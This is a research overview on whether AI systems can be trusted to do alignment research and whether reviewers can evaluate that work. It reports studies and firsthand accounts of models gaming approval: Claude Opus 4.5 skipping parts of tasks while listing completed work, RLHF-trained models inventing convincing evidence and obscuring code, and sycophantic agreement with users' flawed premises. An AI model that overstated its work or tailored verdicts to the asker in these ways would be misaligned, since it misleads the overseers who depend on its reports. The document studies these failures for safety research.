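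A participant in the 2022 discussion had cited cryptography as a warning that informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily. Christiano answered that there was "basically no question" that recognising a good cryptosystem is easier than generating one, and that recognising an attack is likewise easier than generating one. The participant replied with the example of AES, a very widely used cipher. Designing it may have taken about a tenth of the effort people had already spent learning which attacks a good cipher must resist, and even now nobody can prove that it is secure. So judging a cipher is fairly easy for someone who knows the standard attacks, but only because many people spent a long time discovering them. Alignment researchers are still discovering what can go wrong. The participant also asked how anyone would know when to stop looking for hidden flaws and "actually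 hit the run button".

A reviewer can also be better at judging proposals than at producing them and still not judge them well enough. Suppose that one in ten proposals is sound, and that a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones and rejects 90% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer will accept 90 sound ones and 90 flawed ones, so only half of what they accept is sound. For 99% of accepted proposals to be sound, the reviewer would have to reject about 99.9% of the flawed ones.

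Leike saw this problem. He wrote in the same discussion that rejecting bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, since a developer can use more computing power to generate further proposals. He thought it unlikely that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, though he didn't rule it out for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He was pretty optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. But the reviewer in the example might be much better at evaluating proposals than at generating them and still accept 90 flawed ones.

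### A target no higher than the best human researchers

Carlsmith argues that humans don't need to judge a superintelligence's research to build an alignment MVP, because the MVP only has to match top human experts. People already identify the best human research by reading it, and researchers have to judge their own work as they produce it. Carlsmith also responds to people who would prefer that humans solve alignment by themselves. If human researchers could eventually do this, they must be able to recognise a solution when they have one, which raises the question of why they couldn't recognise an equally good solution from an AI.

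His own answer is that they may only be able to evaluate research by other humans, whose good faith they can usually assume. A participant in the 2022 discussion similarly said that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but that probably no one has selected them to look secure when they aren't.

Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest and most pessimistic writers, who said that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano. Yudkowsky says that he and Christiano are both honest and that people still can't tell who is right. He expects this to be even harder when the authors are "aliens who are possibly lying". Even if the AIs don't lie, a developer who wants research at the level of a top human expert has to decide whose opinion of the research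 counts.

Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. Physics and biology have dissenters too, and alignment is a young field whose disputes may shrink with more work. If they persisted even after vastly more human research, important decision-makers could easily remain wrong however much time they had. That would give reason to doubt that research of top human quality is good enough, whether humans or AIs produce it.

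So the argument works only against people who think humans could solve alignment unaided. Someone who doubts this can accept every step and remain pessimistic. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that humans couldn't do it. In that case he would consider never building superintelligence, or first finding ways to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers. Automated research could still help by producing evidence that the situation was this bad.

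Human reviewers could also stay involved after an alignment MVP is built. The AI systems could continue their research while people evaluated it and intervened only when they found a problem. The research wouldn't have to wait for human review, but reviewers would have to find any problem before it was too late.

### Judging the work and judging its author

If knowing a colleague's intentions helps people judge that colleague's paper, developers can try to learn something similar about an AI. Carlsmith therefore wants to combine output-focused and process-focused evaluation, as the detective in his alibi example does.

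He gives another example that is closer to research. A manager's code review may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but not bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose. If the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding bugs, the same review is adequate. Evidence about the author can therefore lower the standard the review has to meet.

Most checks that people consider output-focused depend on such evidence more than people realize. Engineers have standard tests for whether a solar cell works, which are reliable for cells from an ordinary company. Carlsmith isn't confident that these tests would expose a faulty cell that an arbitrarily powerful superintelligence had designed to pass them. An AI at the level of a top human expert would be much less of a problem, which is another reason to aim for that level.

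Developers could get evidence about an AI author in several ways. They could study how it behaves on problems they can check and infer how it behaves on the rest. They could train it to imitate a trusted researcher so closely that they would expect it to act like that person in areas they can't evaluate, although Carlsmith calls it a very open question whether this would work. Or they could examine the model's internals. In the extreme case, if they could see that an AI was trying its hardest to do good research, they would have strong evidence about work they couldn't evaluate directly. Even Yudkowsky, who says that people can't evaluate alignment research, makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He thinks researchers in that area can see their results and verify that they are good.

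But an AI that tries its hardest might still share its reviewers' blind spot and make the kind of innocent mistake that worries Dai. To rely on process-focused evaluation here, developers also need evidence that the AI is competent at this kind of question. They can't get that evidence from its past record if nobody knows which of its earlier conceptual answers were right.

Wentworth raised a related difficulty in a discussion with Christiano. Human authors can see their own thinking and can sometimes explain it well enough for others to trust the process as well as the result. Faking a thought process is harder for a human than faking a result. Wentworth expects an AI to think so differently from people that faking a line of reasoning they can follow would be easier for it than actually reasoning that way. He was speculating about future systems, and developers could partly test this by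 comparing a model's written reasoning with its internal computation.

### What commercial pressure would and wouldn't fix

Capabilities researchers, like alignment researchers, need better ways to evaluate AI work. Models already cheat on the kinds of coding tasks that capabilities researchers depend on. A company might also ask a sycophantic model to help plan its route to more powerful AI, and the plan might fail because the model repeated the company's mistaken assumptions. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because such faults slow capabilities research as well as alignment research, and companies have strong financial reasons to fix them.

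Business strategies, product designs and cancer research are also hard to evaluate. A business strategy eventually makes money or doesn't, but it's hard to train an AI on results that take years to arrive, so companies will want ways to judge such work earlier. If alignment research is no harder to evaluate than biology, developers who have automated top-level biology would probably have methods they could use for alignment too.

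Carlsmith concedes several limits to this. Mistakes elsewhere may do less harm. If sycophancy ruins a training run, the company can try again, but if it leaves a critical flaw in the argument that a powerful AI is safe, there may be no second attempt. Companies might also focus on automating AI research during a period of very fast progress and turn to biology too late to help. And they might solve the evaluation problem indirectly, by training on tasks with clear scores until the AI becomes good at everything else. That could require a much more powerful and dangerous system than an alignment MVP.

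Carlsmith's largest reservation is that conceptual alignment research may be harder to evaluate than work in any of these other fields. A reader of his essay suggested that the market would push companies to make AI good at conceptual work, because normal science needs it. Carlsmith agreed, if the reader meant conceptual thinking. A biologist needs good concepts to interpret an experiment, but can then run another one. Companies could therefore build AI that is excellent at conceptual thinking in biology without learning how to judge an argument that no experiment will test.

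Commercial pressure also works best on faults that somebody notices and is harmed by, such as code that doesn't run. Customers are much less likely to complain about a subtle error in a developer's reasoning about its next model, and competition could push the developer to release the model before anyone finds the error.

### How much conceptual research has to come first

The evaluation problem would matter less if people needed little new conceptual research before they could trust AI systems with the rest. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can get to an alignment MVP mainly by doing much more of the empirical work they already do. He compares automating conceptual research to building an AI physicist, which wouldn't necessarily require people to make many discoveries in physics first. He gives a similar answer to people who think that progress in ethics must come first.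 An AI may need to reason about ethics as well as humans do, but its developers needn't advance the subject themselves.

Others reply that aligning a superintelligence will take a deep theoretical understanding of minds and values, just as building a rocket takes a deep understanding of rockets. Carlsmith agrees, and accepts that a lot of the theory is still missing, but he asks how much of the theory behind rockets and nuclear reactors was impossible to check by experiment or mathematics. He also disputes the argument that experiments are useless because nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would seize power when given a real chance. People often predict behaviour they haven't tested. He can be quite confident that his acquaintance Bob wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher's knife, even though he has never handed Bob one. This is a fair answer to the claim that experiments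 can never support such predictions, but it doesn't establish that they will support predictions about a superintelligence, since people know far more about humans than about superintelligences.

Commenters on Wentworth's 2025 post had a similar disagreement. One argued that unaided humans aren't remotely on track to align superintelligence within ten years. If it arrives by then and anyone knows how to align it, the method will probably depend on new ideas from AI systems. In that case people can't avoid asking AI for new research agendas, and even a narrower-sounding request such as "solve interpretability" is hardly better defined than "solve alignment". Another commenter planned instead to build trustworthy AI systems that could replace all human safety researchers without being superintelligent. This might take some new ideas, but the commenter didn't think it would take new research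 agendas to make the systems substantially more likely to be well aligned, competent at open-ended work and wise.

If that is right, people could stay with research they understand fairly well and leave the most difficult conceptual questions to their successors. They would still have to judge whether the successors were trustworthy. Carlsmith accepts that this is partly a conceptual judgement, though he notes that engineers also combine different kinds of evidence when they argue that a reactor or an aircraft is safe. He also allows that building an alignment MVP may require major conceptual advances after all. Most of those would have to come from humans or weaker AI systems, because the alignment MVP wouldn't exist yet.

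### Leike's view in 2026

Leike is more optimistic about alignment in *Alignment is not solved* than he has been before, but he doesn't claim that people can already evaluate every kind of alignment research. He says current models are still on "easy mode" because people can read and understand what they produce. He expects people to be able to do the same with the work of a roughly human-level automated researcher, since its reviewers would be working in their own field. He thinks such a system is now within reach through incremental improvements to existing models. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models have passed the brainstorming interview that its alignment team uses for research candidates. This is some evidence of conceptual ability, although the grade is a human judgement of how good the ideas look.

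Leike is less encouraging about hard fuzzy tasks. His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision of them but made little progress, and they don't really know why. He suggests working around the problem. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment, and elsewhere they could write a scoring guide and refine it until it was hard to cheat. Where a model lacks good research taste, they could let it try many ideas, filter the findings and have it replicate the most interesting ones repeatedly. His team currently spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions based on taste, so he expects large gains even if humans keep making them.

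In an April 2026 post on X, Leike acknowledged that most alignment research isn't very crisp and requires research taste to evaluate. He said this was why Anthropic had set its automated researchers to work on scalable oversight, in the hope that progress there would let them take on fuzzier problems. In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) still called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

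Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, doubts that developers can work around fuzzy judgement in this way. In a reply to Leike that he also posted under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, he argued that the whole research process involves such judgement. A model that writes a new codebase makes dozens of small judgements about how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Reviewers can't double-check them all, and repeating a study with copies of the same model may also repeat the same mistake. This is a serious problem for Leike's plan to leave matters of taste to humans, because his team may spend little time on taste even though it affects almost everything a model does.

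Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike and Carlsmith both work at Anthropic, so two of the main advocates of this approach belong to a company that intends to use it. Their colleague Evan Hubinger, the company's Alignment Science Lead, sounds less hopeful. He wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on course to succeed, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Leike also calls that problem unsolved, but he hopes people won't have to solve it directly, because they can first build an AI researcher whose work they can judge.

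## Whether training for approval produces errors that reviewers miss

Leike counts on people being able to judge a model's work by reading it. But developers also use people's judgments to train the model, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this training to remove the errors that raters notice and leave the ones they miss. If later reviewers have the same blind spots as the raters, they will catch a smaller share of the errors even if they are as careful as before.

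### Which errors survive

Even a simple filter has this effect. Suppose an AI writes 100 flawed proposals. Half contain a blatant error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers catch 50 in total. If the developer discards those, 5 proposals with blatant errors and 45 with subtle ones remain. Equally skilled reviewers who read the remaining 50 will catch only 9, so the detection rate drops from 50% to 18%.

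The filter helped by removing half of the flawed proposals. But reviewers who still believe they catch half of all flaws will find 9 and assume they missed about 9 more, when they missed 41.

Training does more than filter a model's answers, because it changes what the model writes next. Suppose a model can either make a real attempt at a problem or put its effort into making an answer look finished. The model needn't choose knowingly, since training reinforces whichever habit gets better ratings. Suppose also that real attempts at a hard problem succeed 10% of the time, and that raters accept 90% of sound answers and miss the flaw in 10% of failed attempts. They then accept 18% of real attempts. If they miss the flaw in 40% of the polished answers, they accept those more than twice as often as real attempts, so training favours polish. On an easier problem, where real attempts succeed 70%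 of the time, raters accept 66% of them, and training favours real attempts instead.

The same raters can therefore train a model to give correct answers to easy problems and answers that only look correct to hard ones. Imperfect raters can still prevent this. In the example, real attempts earn more reward on average, even on the hard problem, once raters catch more than 82% of the polished failures. Christiano's example of the sociopathic employee uses the same idea.

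Choosing the best-looking of several drafts has a similar effect without any training. Let a rater's score for a draft be its merit plus its persuasiveness, where persuasiveness means anything that raises the score without making the draft more correct. Suppose both follow a normal distribution and vary independently. The best of 100 drafts will then score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but only part of that lead is merit. Measured in standard deviations of merit, the winner's expected lead is

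2.5 / √(1 + *r*²)

where *r* is the spread of persuasiveness divided by the spread of merit. When the two spreads are equal, the winner is about 1.8 standard deviations better than the average draft. When persuasiveness varies twice as much as merit, the figure is about 1.1. A rater who could see merit alone would get the full 2.5.

The winner is still better than average in every case, so choosing by appearance has some value, but being better than average doesn't make an alignment proposal right. Suppose a draft is sound only if its merit is at least three standard deviations above average, which is true of about one draft in 740. A batch of 100 then contains a sound draft about 13% of the time. The rater's favourite is sound only 5 or 6% of the time if merit and persuasiveness vary equally, and about 2% of the time if persuasiveness varies twice as much. These figures are probably too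 pessimistic in one respect, because a correct argument is often easier to make convincing, and the model assumes that merit and persuasiveness are unrelated.

### What a lower detection rate costs

The reviewer in the previous section, who rejected 90% of flawed proposals, still accepted as many flawed ones as sound ones. More generally, the share of accepted proposals that are sound is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

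where *p* is the share of all proposals that are sound, *s* is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer accepts, and *d* is the detection rate. If 5% of proposals are sound and the reviewer accepts 90% of those, the result is 32% at a detection rate of 90% and 11% at a detection rate of 60%. The table gives the result for other values, with *s* fixed at 90%.

| Detection rate | 5% of proposals sound | 20% sound | 50% sound |
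|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 32% | 69% | 90% |
| 60% | 11% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 6% | 24% | 56% |

A fall in the detection rate can be harmless if the work improves enough. When detection falls from 90% to 60%, reviewers miss 40% of flaws instead of 10%, a fourfold increase. To compensate, the odds that a proposal is sound must also rise fourfold, which means the share of sound proposals must go from 5% to about 17%. Approval training might well achieve this on some tasks. Finding out whether it does harm requires measuring both how much the work improves and how much worse reviewers get at judging it.

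### An experiment with known answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval produces errors that reviewers miss, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

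Wen and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning against an imitation of human approval. For the reading task they tried two imitations, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming they had too few human judgements to learn from, so they rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a couple of simple tests.

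Finally, they had 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per question and the student programmers had ten. Training barely improved correctness on either task, but the evaluators' judgement changed a lot.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
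|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column is 100% minus the detection rate. Detection of wrong programs, for example, fell from about 70% to 52%. Wen and colleagues calculated this column only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the problems were the same. Evaluators didn't put in less time either, as readers used their full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

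The outputs also show how training produced the effect. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which is easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, including invented statistics, was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to locate.

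In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training for approval produced errors that reviewers missed, though nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The researchers also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. A similar detector had almost perfectly recognised bad code from a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than chance on the approval-trained model. So a tool that catches deliberate sabotage may be no help against errors that a model has learned to make look good.

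There are good reasons not to carry the numbers over to alignment research. The models were small by the standards of 2024, with about seven billion parameters. The programming reward partly built in the result, since a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. The result did extend beyond those two, however, because evaluators wrote their own tests, which the model never saw. Three minutes is also too short to read the whole passage. Most importantly, the reading task's answer key came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, so by construction people with enough time could usually find the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that approval training can mislead hurried people about questions that unhurried people can settle, but not that it would mislead the unhurried people too.

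### Overselling in newer models

By 2026, experienced users were describing something similar in far more capable systems. In the Redwood Research essay quoted earlier, Ryan Greenblatt writes that AIs' ability to make their work look good seems to be improving faster than their ability to do it well, especially where checking is hard. He often thought the work was going well and later found that it had gone much worse than he believed.

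Greenblatt's clearest example is unfinished work. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published result, and told it to be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When reporting on large tasks, it tended to list everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and play down what was missing. The skipped parts were usually harder and less easy to check with a program. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded leaving out the parts where a failure would have been obvious. If so, the model had learned to avoid visible errors rather than errors in general, as we would expect for hard problems from the arithmetic above.

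Yet when he asked the model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said right away that it had not. This is reassuring, since it suggests that users can easily uncover the problem by asking. But asking wouldn't help with an error that the model can't detect either.

Greenblatt is describing his own experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and says he uses AIs in an unusual way, often on very difficult tasks that run for a long time unsupervised. He found Opus 4.6 significantly better on this point. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost entirely gone. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work may not be much easier than doing it. Conceptual alignment research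 closely fits that description. If both predictions are right, the faults that people notice will mostly disappear, and users may come to trust the models more on the tasks where the problem remains.

The developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, are better controlled than Greenblatt's impressions. Because the tasks have no honest solution, any apparent success is suspect, and the testers can count the cases. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible. The figures measure how often a model misrepresents its work when it can't succeed, not how often a reviewer without that knowledge would have believed it. They also can't be used to compare Claude Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5, since one figure counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports.

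### How much expert reviewers miss anyway

Training for approval matters more if reviewers already miss many errors. Medical journals have measured how many their own reviewers miss by planting errors in papers. In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many they found.

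A larger trial had similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers, each with nine major errors, to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% each time. They most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

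These percentages aren't detection rates in the sense used here, because a reviewer can recognise a paper as bad after finding just one of its nine errors. If each error had an independent one-in-three chance of discovery, a reviewer would find at least one of them 97% of the time. A plausible but flawed alignment proposal may be harder to recognise as bad, since it may have only one fatal error, which would bring the reviewer's chance closer to one in three.

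Putting that figure straight into the formula would be a mistake. Clinical trials have well-known standards, so reviewers in medicine know what to look for, and they still missed most of the planted errors. But in the one trial that timed them, reviewers took a little under two hours per manuscript, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. A developer deciding whether to build a superintelligence on a proposal could surely spend longer. The people who planted the errors also had not optimised them against any reviewer. The trials therefore show that ordinary expert review misses many errors, but not whether AI-written errors would be harder to catch.

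### Persuasion by volume

An AI system could also win acceptance for a flawed proposal by arguing for it in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare.

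The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AIs moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and counting only the accurate claims made the prediction worse.

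The finding about accuracy is more worrying for research reviewers than the contest with the debaters. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were actually wrong (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If raters behave like this, training a model for approval will reward it for making more claims and do little to reward accuracy.

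But the experts in this research did the persuading, and their audience was ordinary participants in an online survey. An alignment researcher reading a proposal knows the subject and can stop to check a claim. The data slightly support the idea that knowledge helps, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Time helped more. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A reviewer who returned to a proposal after a few months might therefore judge it more soberly, though the developer may have acted on it by then.

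No experiment described so far gave experts ample time to judge alignment theory. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had minutes, and the journal reviewers read clinical research. Greenblatt has the expertise and has worked with these systems for a long time, but nobody has a list of the errors he missed. The evidence makes it likely that approval training can cause hurried reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors, and there is a good argument that the effect extends beyond them. The size of the effect on careful experts judging conceptual questions is unknown.

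### Better raters and training on correctness

The most hopeful result comes from Wen and colleagues, who also trained models with actual correctness as the reward instead of an imitation of human approval. Correctness improved, and the models' errors misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inevitably produce convincing errors. The problem came from what the training rewarded, which suggests that a better reward would reduce or remove it.

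One way to improve the reward is to use better raters. In the earlier example, raters who catch 80% of the polished failures still favour polish on the hard problem, but raters who catch 85% favour real work. A modest improvement near that tipping point would change what the model learns and make later reviewers' job easier.

Experiments provide only limited evidence that such an improvement is easy to get. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, *BMJ* reviewers received a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and training only slightly affected how many errors they found. A Cochrane review of ten studies likewise concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Selecting reviewers looks more promising than training them. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 around the average of 2.58 errors. If all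 reviewers had been equally good and had found errors independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore probably much better than others, and a developer could look for the better ones by planting its own errors.

Giving raters more time may not be enough either. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, one of the two training signals came from people told to do their best with no time limit. Training on that signal still raised approval of wrong answers from 41% to 65%. The cause is unclear. The raters may have had blind spots, or the reward model may have imitated their good judgements only crudely. If the reward model was the problem, better raters would help only if developers also got better at training reward models to imitate them.

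Several reviewers can catch more flawed proposals than one reviewer can. Suppose a developer accepts a proposal only if three reviewers all approve it, and each has a detection rate of 60%. If they miss flaws independently, together they catch about 94% of flawed proposals. They also reject more sound ones, but if 5% of proposals are sound, the share of accepted proposals that are sound still rises from 11% with one reviewer to about 37% with three. The gain disappears if all three miss the same flaws. Training on many people's ratings would leave the kinds of errors that reviewers all miss, because an error that even a few raters noticed would have reduced the model's reward.

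Bowkis and colleagues accept that human judgement would improve with careful selection and training of judges, interfaces that make an AI point out its important decisions, and structured group deliberation. They still expect these measures to be insufficient, because human judgement has limits that no procedure removes. That is plausible for research by a superintelligence, but less obvious for research by a system at the level of a top human expert, which is all that Carlsmith's plan initially requires.

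Training on correctness avoids human blind spots, but someone has to know the correct answers. Wen and colleagues had them because they chose tasks with an answer key. Conceptual alignment research has none, so a developer who wanted to copy their successful control condition would need a substitute. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two. One is to use questions that experts in a field can judge easily and outsiders can't, and to treat the experts' verdict as the truth. The other is to use research projects that were finished after the model's training data ends, so that the developer knows the outcome and the model doesn't. Both could be used for measurement as well as training. A researcher could train one model on outsiders' approval and another on the experts' verdicts, then give the outsiders several weeks to review both models' work and count the errors they miss. A large difference between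 the models would be much stronger evidence that training for approval produces errors reviewers miss than any result from a three-minute review.

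## Whether AI systems tell alignment researchers what they already believe

The models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to write errors that could mislead almost any hurried reader, whereas sycophantic errors depend on who is asking. A sycophantic model fits its answers to the user's views or wishes, even when that makes them less accurate. If two researchers with opposite views ask about the same argument, it may encourage both. It would then have misled at least one of them, though neither would notice anything odd in their own conversation.

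Alignment researchers are vulnerable to being told what they already believe because they usually have a view before they consult a model. A team that asks how to align superintelligence will probably describe the problem in terms of the approach it already favours. In one of the routes to disaster that Wentworth describes, the model responds with clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas.

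### How a model comes to agree

The best-known explanation is that human raters prefer agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using an existing set of human choices between pairs of answers. They had a language model label how the answers in each pair differed, such as in assertiveness, and checked which differences predicted the raters' choices. Raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Training on such choices rewards a model for inferring the user's views and repeating them.

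In another test, Sharma and colleagues asked AI assistants to comment on an argument and told them that the user liked it, disliked it or had written it. The assistants' comments on the same argument became more positive or negative to match. The assistants date from 2023, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models, but the test design is still good.

A commercial product had the same problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the formal evaluations and user trials looked good. None of those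 evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

Reinforcement learning on ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. One early experimenter found none in OpenAI's untuned text models but a lot in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned on selected examples without reinforcement learning. Earlier models tuned in the same way weren't sycophantic, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the method.

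A model can only tailor its answers to users' beliefs if it can infer them, and a question about alignment theory usually reveals them. People from different schools use different concepts, cite different authors and worry about different failures. Removing the user's name doesn't hide these differences. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already have a record of the user's position.

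Long conversations add to the problem because the model's earlier concessions become part of the text it responds to. If, for example, a model has a 10% chance of dropping a correct objection each time the user pushes back, and never raises a dropped objection again, the objection has about a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds. Someone who develops a theory with an assistant over several weeks will push back far more than ten times.

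### What it looks like in theoretical work

A researcher might believe the overstated claim from the off-switch game, that an AI uncertain about human preferences will accept being switched off. If she asks her AI assistant how to answer critics who say that overseers make mistakes, it may give her reasons to think such mistakes are rare. That answer is hard to fault, since she asked for a defence.

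Next the researcher asks, "Since uncertain AIs accept shutdown, how should we handle several overseers who disagree?" The assistant answers without challenging the false premise. It may even prove a theorem about several overseers. Every line of the proof could be correct, and the result would look like progress, but her larger theory would still assume that the AI stays uncertain and that the overseers are reliable.

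The failure a researcher is least likely to notice comes when she asks for criticism. The assistant objects to her notation, recommends related work and suggests that a later paper could relax the assumption about rational overseers. That assumption is the fatal flaw in her idea, but the assistant has presented relaxing it as an optional extension, so she fixes the notation and concludes that her idea has survived a review.

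None of this proves that the assistant is sycophantic, because an assistant that always missed the case of the toddler in the self-driving car would behave in much the same way, whoever asked.

### A test that needs no answer key

A tester could separate the two explanations by removing the off-switch paper's section on fallible overseers and giving the rest to fresh copies of a model. The tester would present it to some copies as "my proposal", to others as the work of a rival who the user thinks is mistaken, and to the rest with no author named. The tester would then ask each copy for the most serious flaw and whether it is fatal.

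Suppose the model identifies the assumption about overseers as fatal in 40% of runs when the user claims the proposal, 60% when no author is named and 75% when it is attributed to a rival. The 35-point difference between the user's version and the rival's is the effect of changing the stated author. The model also misses the flaw in 40% of the runs with no named author, and sycophancy can't explain those misses.

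A model may criticize a rival's work whether or not the work deserves it, so the tester also needs a sound version of the paper, which states its assumptions and claims no more than the theorem shows. Suppose the model reports a fatal flaw in the flawed version 40% of the time when the paper is presented as the user's and 75% of the time when it is presented as a rival's. For the sound version, suppose the rates are 15% and 50%. The model is then harsher on the rival but no better at telling the two versions apart, because the difference between them is 25 percentage points in both cases.

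This test suits conceptual research because comparing a model's verdicts across askers doesn't require knowing the right answer. Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who submitted it, so if a model's verdict changes with the author, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. An author's identity can be evidence, as in process-focused evaluation, but "my proposal" from an unknown user provides almost none. The tester should use an unpublished argument, since current models were probably trained on the off-switch paper and criticism of it.

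### Asking models to prove false theorems

In mathematics, researchers can plant a false premise and know that it is false. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from 2025 competitions and had a language model, guided by the solutions, turn them into false but plausible statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined the statements and discarded weak ones, leaving 504. For example, one problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the false version was to prove that it has none.

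Petrov and colleagues measured how often ten models "proved" a false statement without noticing the problem. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 the highest, at 70.2%. Most models did worse on harder problems. Among the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. If the pattern holds outside mathematics, models would be more likely to accept false claims in alignment theory, where the most important problems are unsolved.

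*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a similar test at research level. It contains 87 false statements based on the abstracts of mathematics papers from February to April 2026. A model passes on a statement if it responds that the statement is false or that it can't find a proof. The same models answered research-level questions with definite answers, which gives a rough measure of their mathematical skill.

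| Model | Research questions answered correctly | False statements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

The top three models are within eight points of each other on the research questions, but their scores on false statements range from 16% to 72%. So being good at mathematics doesn't by itself make a model good at resisting false premises. That ability can change quickly, as it did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and newer models may do better still.

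Both benchmarks describe these failures as sycophancy, but their main results don't compare how models respond to different askers. A model might attempt the proof because it defers to the user, because it learned in training that exam questions have answers, or because it misses the flaw.

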